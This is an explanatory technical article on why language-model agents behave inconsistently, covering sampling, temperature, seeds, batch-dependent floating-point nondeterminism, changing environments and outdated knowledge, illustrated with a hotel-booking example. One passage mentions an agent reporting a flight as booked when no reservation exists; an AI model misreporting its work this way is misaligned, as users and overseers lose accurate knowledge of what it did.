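# Why language-model agents act inconsistently: sampling, nondeterministic inference, changing environments and outdated knowledge

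## What does it mean for an AI agent to behave inconsistently?

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks by running a language model in a loop. The model picks an action, such as a web search or a payment. Other software executes the action and returns the result to the model, which picks the next one. Companies use such agents to write code, answer customers and make bookings. An agent behaves inconsistently when it receives the same task twice under the same conditions and acts differently. In tests for *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents repeated 50 tasks under unchanged conditions. Scores varied between runs on 18% of the tasks for the most consistent model and on 46% for the least consistent.

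Someone looking at a single bad run can rarely tell why it went badly. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a developer may be unable to tell whether the cause was a defect, an unlucky random sample, a condition in the environment, or some mixture of these. Four sources recur, each entering the agent's loop at a different place: random sampling of the model's output, small numerical differences in the computation behind that output, events that change the world while the agent is working, and knowledge that is outdated or wrong.

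### From tokens to actions

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into a probability distribution over the next token. Nearly all of the probability falls on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it is spread over many words after "My favourite colour is". Software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature adjusts the distribution before the pick, either concentrating it on the most probable tokens or spreading it more evenly. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

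A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn a text into probabilities. Developers set them by training the model on very large collections of text, and the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. Its outputs about hotel chains or airline rules therefore reflect information from training, unless the text it is given includes something newer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers keep a released model current without repeating all of its initial training by training it further or connecting it to databases of recent facts.

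On its own, a model only produces text. Software called a scaffold turns that text into actions. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a scaffold may combine the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier actions into the text that the model reads, and it may check that the model's output has the right form. The agent acts mostly through tools, which are functions that the model can call by writing a name and arguments, such as a hotel search with a city and a date.

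Anthropic's guide to testing, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats an agent as the model and the scaffold working together. The trajectory is the full record of one run, including its outputs, tool calls and results. The guide distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent can end a run by saying that a flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation.

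### The loop in two steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest hotel room in Lisbon for two people on the night of 12 March. The user wants free cancellation until the day before and will pay at most €150, including taxes. The agent has one tool that searches listings and another that books rooms. The search returns two serious candidates, both with free cancellation. Hotel A costs €118 in total. Hotel B costs €111 plus a city tax of €8, or €119 in total. The agent should book Hotel A because it is €1 cheaper.

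Write $s_t$ for the state of the world at step $t$: which rooms are free, at what price and on what terms. The agent never has access to all of this. It receives observations $o_t$, beginning with the user's request and continuing with things like a page of search results, and it takes actions $a_t$. What it has to go on is the history of both:

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

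Every turn of the loop then consists of two steps. The agent draws an action, and the environment produces a new state and a new observation:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, e_t)$$

The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from", and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, which *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines as a mapping from the history to a probability distribution over actions. Because an action is a string of tokens, its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. $P$ describes how the environment responds.

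The remaining symbol, $e_t$, is an exogenous event, a change that the agent did not cause. Many formal descriptions leave it out. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, make the next state a function of only the present state and the agent's action. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) uses a random transition that depends on the same two things. Neither has a separate term for events such as another guest taking the last room. Many test environments leave out such events too, because they are static, which *STT-Arena* (2026) describes as meaning that the state of the world changes only when the agent uses a tool. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, built a test in which the environment also changes independently of the agent, which is closer to a real booking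 site.

### Where the four sources enter

Four runs of the hotel task can each go wrong in a different way. The first three runs use the same listings. Hotel B has the lower headline price, but hotel A costs less once tax is included, so suppose the model is almost evenly split when it has to name one, with a probability of 50.1% for A and 49.9% for B.

At the usual temperature of one, the software draws a token from this near-tie and gets Hotel B. Another run could end with Hotel A even if the model and the world were the same. This is sampling randomness, which the $\sim$ in the agent's step represents.

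**The computation of the probabilities.** In another run, the operator has set the temperature to zero (greedy decoding), so the software should choose Hotel A every time. But the probabilities come from a long calculation whose last digits can vary between requests. In this run, the variation makes Hotel B slightly more probable than Hotel A, so the software chooses B. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) distinguishes intentional nondeterminism, which comes from sampling, from unintentional nondeterminism, which comes from factors such as the other requests a server is processing at the same time. Inference nondeterminism is the unintentional kind, and it changes $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$ itself, before any sampling takes place.

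**The state transition.** In a third run, the agent correctly picks Hotel A, but another customer takes A's last refundable room between the search and the booking. The booking tool returns an error, and the agent stops without booking anything, although Hotel B was still free and within the limit. The event $e_t$ had changed the state, so the agent's information was a few seconds out of date. Problems with outside services belong here too. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists their slow responses, rate limits and unstable replies among the reasons repeated trials differ.

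**The beliefs behind the policy.** In the fourth run, the listings also include Hotel C, at €104. C belongs to a chain whose standard rate allowed free cancellation when the model's training data were collected, but the chain has since changed its rule. The agent books C without opening the terms, and the user can't cancel the booking. "Beliefs" is shorthand here for the assumptions about the world, and about how it responds to actions, that underlie the agent's choices. Researchers also call these a world model. Some are stored in the weights $\theta$ and some in the history $h_t$, and an old note in the history can mislead the agent just as old training data can.

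Developers sometimes tell a model how to handle the limits of its training data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reports that in September 2024 Anthropic added a line to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's standing instructions for questions about events after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. The line told the model to give the user that date and not to call the events unverified. Such an instruction helps when a user asks about news, but it helps less with the hotel booking, where nobody has asked whether the rule is still in force.

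Sampling and inference nondeterminism make repeated runs differ even when the conditions are identical. The rival customer changes the conditions between runs, so the agent may be right to behave differently. The outdated cancellation rule might not cause any difference between runs, since the agent could book Hotel C all ten times.

The loop also explains why a small cause can have a large effect. Each action and its result become part of the history from which the model computes the next action, so two runs that first differ by one token may stay different to the end. Abichandani and colleagues stress that greedy decoding does not prevent this, because a slightly different reply from a tool can change what the agent does next even when the software makes no random choices.

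### Inconsistent, wrong and unintended

People often call an agent "unreliable" when its runs differ, when its result is wrong, or when it does something the user never meant. These complaints are different and need separate tests.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call an agent consistent if it behaves the same way each time someone runs it under identical conditions. Their measure of outcome consistency is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs on a task. In one of their examples, an airline agent approves a refund request in three of five identical attempts. If approval is the correct decision, $\hat p$ is 0.6 and the score is 0.04, close to the minimum of zero. An agent that approves all five gets a score of 1, and so does an agent that denies all five, because the measure is designed to ignore which decision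 is correct.

Runs can also reach the same result by different steps. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes the sequence of tools an agent calls from the arguments it passes to them, and starts from the hypothesis that the sequence varies much less than the arguments. In the hotel task, every run may search and then book, with only the name of the hotel changing.

Abichandani and colleagues combine such differences into one number. They compare two independent runs from the same history action by action and score each pair of actions $d = 0$ if they are equivalent, $d = 1$ if they contradict each other and $d = 0.5$ if it is unclear. Inconsistency is the expected value of the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t d_t$, where $\gamma$ is a number below one that gives later steps less weight. If two runs search alike, read the terms alike and then book different hotels, they contribute $0.9^2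 \times 1 = 0.81$ when $\gamma$ is 0.9. This weighting suits booking tasks poorly because the step that costs money comes last and so counts least, though one can recompute the score starting just before that step.

Whether a result is wrong depends on a standard outside the runs. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, connect the two questions by splitting an agent's error into a part that repeats and a part that scatters:

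$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Running the same model many times on the same task makes it possible to split its error into bias and variance. If a correct booking scores 1 and anything else scores 0, an agent that gets six runs in ten right has a mean squared error of 0.4. Squared bias accounts for 0.16 of this and variance for 0.24, so 60% of the error comes from inconsistency. An agent that wrongly books Hotel C every time has an error of 1, all of it bias. Because this scoring treats all failures alike, ten runs that fail in ten different ways all score 0 and look perfectly consistent.

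The hotel task can supply an example of every combination:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | Every run searches, compares the totals and books Hotel A. | Every run books Hotel C on the strength of a cancellation rule that no longer applies. |
| **Inconsistent** | Some runs read the cancellation terms first and others compare prices first, but all book Hotel A. | About half the runs book Hotel A and the rest book Hotel B, which costs a euro more. |

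The behavior in the lower left cell is harmless for most users, and sometimes welcome. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that can solve a task in several ways may cope better with obstacles, although this variation makes its work harder to audit. The behavior in the upper right cell is risky because an operator who checks an agent only by repeating the task will not detect the problem.

An agent's behavior can also be judged by what the user intended, which can differ from the official standard. Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader marked this as a failure, even though the simulated customer got a better solution than the test's designers had foreseen. Conversely, an agent can do the job as written but break a rule that the user cared about and never mentioned. An unintended result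 does not by itself show that an agent pursues a goal of its own. The booking at Hotel C, for example, was unintended but resulted from a wrong fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "misaligned" for a system with a propensity to act against the intentions of its developers or users.

### Ruling out the instructions

Unclear instructions can also make an agent behave inconsistently. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its words and the available context together do not settle which actions the user wants, so the same sentence may be underspecified in only some contexts. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines ambiguous instructions as a cause of unreliable performance on repeated tasks, separate from randomness in the model or the environment.

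Ambiguous or incomplete instructions can make an agent much less likely to succeed. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested agents on 48 tasks, each written in one complete version and six in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models in four scaffolds ran every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. With complete instructions, agents finished the task and respected its constraints in 76.5% of runs. This fell to 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when it was missing. When the constraints were missing, agents still finished the task in 77.5% of runs, but none of those runs met the constraints the user had in mind. Part of the drop comes from the study's design, because an agent that stopped to ask a question got no answer and its unfinished run counted as a failure.

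Ambiguity in a request affects an agent's actions through its policy. If the Lisbon request had not said "taxes included", Hotel B at €111 would have been a defensible choice, and the model's probabilities might well have split between the two readings. Sampling would then have picked different readings in different runs, while greedy decoding might have picked the same one every time. From the outside, this split would look the same as the near-tie between A and B. An investigator therefore has to read the request before examining the model, because if the wording left the tax open, booking Hotel B may not have been an error.

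## How does random sampling make an agent act differently on the same task?

Engineers call a language model's token scores logits, and a logit can be any positive or negative number. Software divides the logits by the temperature $T$ and turns the results into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one.

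Suppose an agent is about to name a tool and has only two plausible choices, a search tool with a logit of 2 and a tool for opening a listing with a logit of 1. At temperature 1, the search tool's probability is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 0.73. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5 doubles them to 4 and 2, which raises that probability to 0.88. At 0.1 the logits become 20 and 10, and the probability is 0.99995. In a hundred runs of this step, the agent would open a listing about 27 times at temperature 1, 12 times at 0.5 and almost certainly never at 0.1. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, so at 2 the search tool's probability is only 0.62. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and uses greedy decoding.

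The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits:

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{(z_1 - z_2)/T}$$

A low temperature therefore does little to make close decisions more consistent. In the Lisbon task, the model gave Hotel A 50.1% and Hotel B 49.9%, a gap of 0.004 between their logits. At a temperature of 0.1, Hotel A's share is still only 51%. The operator would have to lower the temperature to 0.001 to raise that share to 98%.

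### Top-p and seeds

Even a sharpened distribution leaves a little probability on thousands of unsuitable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling removes them. The software keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as it needs for their probabilities to add up to at least $p$, rescales those probabilities to sum to one and draws a token. With $p = 0.9$ and four tokens at 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, it keeps the first three, because the first two add up to only 0.85. The fourth can no longer be drawn, and the first token's probability rises to 0.63. A low $p$ can remove all the randomness from a step. At $p = 0.7$, for example, the search tool, with its probability of 0.73, would be the only candidate left. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, lists a default of 1 for both temperature and $p$, which leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and recommends changing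 only one of them.

The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long list of numbers that look random. In the two-tool example, the software could take the next number between 0 and 1 and call the search tool if that number is below 0.73. The same seed produces the same list, and so the same choices if the probabilities are also the same.

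But a seed fixes only the random draws. If a new timestamp in the prompt lowers the search tool's probability from 0.73 to 0.70, a draw of 0.72 now selects the other tool. If one reply is a token longer than before, every later draw applies to a different token. A seed also can't make an agent more reliable. One seed might send the Lisbon agent to Hotel A every time and another to Hotel B every time, and an operator who tried only one seed wouldn't learn how likely the model was to choose the other hotel. Users of hosted models can't count on a seed to repeat results. OpenAI promises only a "best effort" at doing so, and has deprecated both the seed setting and the fingerprint that helped developers notice changes to its servers.

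### Small differences over many steps

Because every action and its result enter the history, a single unusual draw can change the rest of a run. Tasks with more steps leave more chances for such a draw.

If an agent takes its usual choice at each step with probability $q$, it does so at all $n$ steps with probability $q^n$. For $q = 0.95$ and twenty steps, this is $0.95^{20} = 0.36$. Almost two runs in three therefore depart from the usual path at least once, even though the agent rarely departs from it at any single step. The chance that two separate runs both follow the usual path throughout is only 13%.

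Lowering the temperature can make runs much more consistent. If the 0.95 comes from a choice between two tokens, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises it to 0.997, and all twenty steps then go the usual way in 95% of runs. This works only where one token is much more likely than the other. If two tokens are nearly tied at even one of the twenty steps, the runs would still split about evenly there.

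The 36% figure overstates the problem in most tasks, however, because many different paths end equally well. An agent can read the cancellation terms before or after comparing prices and still book Hotel A. It can also mistype a city, get an error and search again. The formula counts both as departures. It also assumes that each step's probability is fixed, but one unusual action may make the next steps more or less predictable. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much sampling matters in practice.

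### Which parts of a run vary

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, the independent researcher Abel Yagubyan tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's address and sending her a message, or finding a free hour in a calendar and booking a meeting. The ten simulated tools always return the same output for the same input, so only the model could vary. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B each ran every task ten times at temperature 1, for a total of 1,140 runs.

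Yagubyan measured the similarity of runs in two ways. Tool sequence similarity compares the lists of tool names, $s_j$ and $s_{j'}$, for every pair among the $N$ runs:

$$\text{TSS} = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{j<j'} \left(1 - \frac{\text{EditDist}(s_j, s_{j'})}{\max(|s_j|, |s_{j'}|)}\right)$$

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one run's list of actions into the other's. If one run searches, opens a listing and books, while another searches and books, the distance is 1. The longer list has three actions, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

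Argument consistency compares what the agent passed to the tools. For run $j$ at step $i$, let $f_{j,i}$ be the set of argument names with their values. The measure is the overlap of two such sets, averaged over the set $S$ of all cases in which two runs both reached the same step:

$$\text{AC} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(j,j',i) \in S} \frac{|f_{j,i} \cap f_{j',i}|}{|f_{j,i} \cup f_{j',i}|}$$

Two booking calls might have the same date and number of guests, but one is for Hotel A and the other is for Hotel B. They share two of the four distinct argument values across both calls, so they score 0.5.

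Tool sequences had an average similarity score of 0.87, and arguments 0.69. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, and varied more in search phrases, date formats and the wording of messages. Sequence similarity ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini. The agents' closing messages were identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons, so a developer who tests an agent by matching its final text will see most runs fail.

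Part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 comes from how the measures are calculated. Argument consistency compares two runs step by step and gives a zero wherever the tools differ. In the example with the extra listing, the second step pairs "open" with "book" and scores zero, so the two runs get 0.5 for arguments even if the calls they share have identical arguments. One extra call early in a run can lower the argument score for every later step, while the sequence score counts it as a single edit.

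In 60% of the cases where runs differed, the first difference came within the first two steps. Even tasks rated hard took an average of only three tool calls, so runs had few later steps at which they could diverge.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, studied somewhat longer runs and newer models. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times at temperature 0.7. The questions required combining facts from several texts, and the models had tools for searching, reading and submitting an answer. Over ten runs of the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced an average of 2.3 different action sequences, GPT-5 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.2. Llama's runs split at the second step on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5.

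### The effect of ambiguous instructions

Four of Yagubyan's 19 tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Get me ready for the investor call." Argument consistency was 0.52 on these tasks and 0.72 on the clearly specified ones, and sequence similarity was 0.79 compared with 0.89. Huang and colleagues had found that ambiguity makes agents fail more often. In Yagubyan's tests, it also made them vary more from run to run, as would be expected if they sampled among several readings of a request.

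*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* concludes from this that clarifying a request does more for consistency than changing the model, but the numbers support a weaker claim. The study reports the effect of ambiguity as a difference between two averages and the effect of the model as a share of the total variation, so the two figures can't be compared directly. On the same scale, ambiguity accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in argument consistency and the choice of model for 8%. Clarifying a request is still easier than changing the model.

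According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification of an ambiguous task where earlier models would have made an assumption. Repeated runs of an agent using such a model could act the same way because they all stop and ask.

### When variation goes with failure

Agents completed 77.1% of the office runs correctly. When a model used very similar tool sequences across runs of the same task (a similarity of 0.90 or more), 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when the sequences were less similar. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with success. Yagubyan infers that varying the tools is a warning sign and that varying the arguments is harmless.

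The scoring gives some reason for caution. A run counted as correct only if it called every tool the task required, so skipping one lowered the similarity score and automatically failed the run. The scoring checked only a few key arguments, and those loosely, so much of the variation in arguments could not have caused a failure. In many real tasks, though, the argument is the whole decision, like the hotel name in the Lisbon booking.

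Difficulty may also explain why inconsistent agents are wrong more often, since a hard task can make an agent both erratic and wrong. Mehta found that models answered 82–87% of questions correctly when they took at most two different paths, and 41–65% when they took four or more. After Mehta adjusted for how hard each question was for all the models, the link remained clear for Gemini 3 Pro, became weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was consistently right on most questions anyway. Variation between runs is useful evidence that an answer may be wrong, but it is weaker evidence for the more capable models.

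Yagubyan's task set is also small, with three or four tasks per category, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. The study used a single temperature and had no comparison at temperature zero, so its scores include the effects of any inference nondeterminism as well as random sampling.

### Why developers do not simply set the temperature to zero

Many current models don't let developers control sampling through temperature or top-p. Reasoning models write out intermediate work before they answer, and OpenAI lets developers choose how much through a setting called reasoning effort. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, requests that set temperature or top-p cause an error unless reasoning effort is "none", and older GPT-5 models always reject these settings. In the GPT-6 guide, OpenAI tells developers to remove them unless reasoning effort is "none", an option GPT-6 Astra does not offer.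 Claude models have also dropped the settings, beginning with Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to models from many companies, ignores them for Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same treatment for Claude 5 Sonnet. Ignoring the settings is riskier than returning an error, because a developer who sends a temperature of zero and gets a normal reply may believe that sampling is off.

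Where the setting is available, zero can cause a different failure. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 models with downloadable weights on questions about supplied documents, at four temperatures and with up to 200,000 tokens of text. Some answers never ended, usually because the model had begun to repeat itself. The study counted every answer that ran into the length limit. With 32,000 tokens of text this was rare at any temperature, but with longer texts it became much more frequent, and for almost every affected model it was worst at zero:

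| Model | Length of text (tokens) | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 200,000 | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

These are among the worst cases, and many models barely showed the problem. The result matters for agents because their histories grow with every tool call. Roig also found that temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in only 60% of the combinations of model, text length and hardware. The differences were usually small, about two percentage points.

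Pipis, Garg and colleagues investigated the cause of this repetition in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025). They gave competition mathematics problems to open reasoning models and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model that generated its training data looped in 4%. If the small model had learned the larger model's output distribution perfectly, it would have looped about as often, so the researchers attribute the loops to errors in what it learned.

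Small models trained to find a path through a graph reproduced one such error. In their training data, a move from the starting point went forward along the correct branch 70% of the time and back to the start 30% of the time. The models could not learn which of the five branches was correct, so they spread the 70% evenly across them. Each branch got 14%, which made "go back" the most probable single move at 30%. Greedy decoding therefore goes back every time and never moves forward, whereas sampling at temperature 1 moves forward in 70% of draws. In a second kind of loop, several moves are about equally good, but a small error makes the model favour one of them, and it shows the same bias whenever a similar decision comes up.

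Raising the temperature breaks these loops but doesn't correct the probabilities that cause them. At high temperatures, the small models rarely looped but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap and argue for better training instead.

### Drawing several answers and voting

Greedy decoding can also miss the model's most probable answer, because it picks the most probable token at each step. Suppose that, when sampling, a model starts a calculation with method X in 40% of runs and gets the wrong total, and starts with methods Y and Z in 30% of runs each and gets the right one. Greedy decoding always starts with X and gets the wrong total, although 60% of sampled runs get the right one.

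Voting makes use of this. The operator samples several complete answers and keeps the one that occurs most often. If each answer is right with probability 0.6, the draws are independent and all the wrong answers agree, a majority of three is right with probability

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648,$$

and a majority of eleven with probability 0.75. The same arithmetic works against the operator when the model is more often wrong than right. At 0.4, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

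Mehta cites earlier gains of 5 to 17 percentage points from voting on problems that a model answers in a single response. For the question-answering agents, a vote among three runs added only 0.1 to 2.0 points. Mehta attributes the smaller gain to errors that tend to repeat across runs, because an early wrong action commits the agent to a wrong path. If most runs make the same early mistake, the wrong answer wins the vote. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 61% of its errors on questions where its runs were consistent with one another, compared with 25% for Llama, which gained the most from voting.

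The runs were more useful as a filter. When the agent answered only if all three runs agreed, accuracy rose to 87–88% for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, 6 to 14 points above a single run. This took three times the computation and left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. For Gemini 3 Pro, the filter added only about one point. Agreement also predicted failure better than the models' stated confidence, which worked little better than chance.

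Those agents only read texts, so repeating a run did no harm. An agent that books rooms can't make three bookings and then vote. The operator has to put the vote before the payment, for instance by sampling the choice of hotel several times and calling the booking tool once. Even then, voting would be an impractical way to choose between Hotel A and Hotel B, because their probabilities are so close that it would take nearly 700,000 draws for the majority to favor Hotel A with 95% certainty. A handful of draws would show that the model is split, and the scaffold could then add up each hotel's price with a calculator.

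## Why can outputs still differ when the temperature is zero?

Setting the temperature to zero selects greedy decoding, which removes the random draw. If the model computed exactly the same logits each time it received the same text, it would always give the same reply. In practice, the logits can change slightly between requests because of rounding differences, which on most servers depend on how many other people are using the service.

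### A sum that depends on its order

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The second 4 is rounded away in the same way, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and gets the exact sum, 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

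This problem is common in language models because they usually compute with few digits. A common format, BF16, uses 16 bits per number and keeps eight significant binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. The next number after 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders. If the small numbers come first, they add up to 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If the 1 comes earlier, each small number is rounded away and the total stays at 1. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps 24 binary digits and gives the same total in both orders, although other sums still differ in their last digit.

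A large model does billions of additions for every token. Even a short sum can give different totals when the numbers are added in a different order. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, the engineer Horace He took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 shuffled orders, and got 102 different totals.

### Why the order depends on other users

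Models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working side by side. To add up a long list of numbers, a GPU can use one core for the whole list, or several cores can each add up a piece and then combine the subtotals. Both methods are correct, but they add the numbers in different orders, so they may round differently.

Which method is faster depends on how many requests the server is processing. A server collects requests from many users into a batch and computes their next tokens together. A large batch contains enough separate lists to keep every core busy, so each core can take whole lists. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits the lists. The batch size depends on how many requests are arriving, which no single user can see or control. The Lisbon agent's logits for Hotel A and Hotel B can therefore change when other users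 send more requests.

He showed the effect with one matrix multiplication. A GPU that repeated it 1,000 times on the same data gave identical results. But when the GPU computed the first row on its own and then again as one of 2,048 rows, the two results for that row differed, even though the other rows don't affect it mathematically.

A calculation is batch-invariant if a request's numerical result doesn't depend on which or how many other requests the server processes with it. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, define this by treating the output as a function. With the model, the hardware and the server's settings held fixed, their definition comes down to

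$$F(x, s; B) = F(x, s; B') \quad \text{for all } B, B'.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $s$ is the sampling seed, and $B$ is the rest of the server's state, such as the other requests in the batch and any data stored from earlier requests.

Most steps in a language model meet this condition automatically because they process each number separately. According to He, three kinds of step need special handling because they add up long lists of numbers.

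The simplest is normalisation, which rescales the numbers representing a token so that they stay in a manageable range. To find the scale, the GPU squares these numbers and averages them. An engineer can make this batch-invariant by always giving all of a token's numbers to one core, even if that leaves other cores idle. This slows small batches somewhat, but they finish quickly anyway.

Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which produces a table of numbers, each the sum of many products. The GPU divides the table into rectangular tiles and gives each core some of them. When there are too few tiles to keep every core busy, fast software splits the sums or switches to a hardware instruction that suits small batches but adds in a different order. The remedy is to use the same tile size and instruction for every batch, which reduced speed by about 20% in He's test.

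Attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens, is the hardest of the three operations to fix. For each new token, the GPU computes a weighted sum over all the tokens before it, so the sum gets longer as the text does. Software usually splits this sum into pieces based on how many GPU cores it will use. A text of 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 when the server is quiet and two pieces of 500 when it is busy. Horace He's solution is to fix the size of the pieces and let their number vary. With pieces of 256 tokens, the same text is split into three full pieces and one of 232, whatever the load.

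How the server processes a prompt can also change the order in which attention adds numbers. The server may process a long prompt all at once or in chunks, and it may reuse stored results for a passage it has already processed. Agents depend on this reuse because each turn of the loop sends the model mostly the same history, with a little added at the end.

### From a rounding error to a different action

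With greedy decoding, a rounding error has no visible effect unless two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities from one such case, where two greedy runs of the same question diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%.

These probabilities correspond to a logit gap of about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step was enough to change the word. The gap in the Lisbon task, 0.004, is about thirty times smaller.

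After the first different token, the two runs continue from different texts. Horace He asked a large model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. They first differed at his birthplace, which 992 answers gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When batch-invariant routines replaced the standard ones, all 1,000 answers matched.

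The split at the birthplace explains little of the variety, since only 1.6% of random pairs of runs would differ there. But no version made up more than 7.8% of the answers, so more than 90% of pairs must have differed somewhere. Nearly all of those differences began after token 103, at other near-ties.

Both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, and a reader would hardly notice the change. But when an agent is choosing, the two nearly tied options can be different hotel names, or opening the cancellation terms and booking without reading them.

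### How much results change

Yuan and colleagues checked whether such differences change test scores. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. One test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the twelve set-ups, in percentage points. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with slightly more precision than BF16.

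| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points is large, about the same as the 9.1 points for the share of heads in thirty coin tosses, so switching off sampling seems to have done little to steady this model's score. The figure comes from only twelve scores, though, and one problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere, compared with only 2.2% with FP32.

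The reasoning models probably varied more because they write much longer answers and because, as Yuan and colleagues found, their two most probable tokens are often very close in probability. Their answers also varied in length. For the Qwen-based reasoning model on AIME 2024, the standard deviation of answer length for a single problem averaged about 9,200 tokens, so the same question could take very different amounts of computation to answer.

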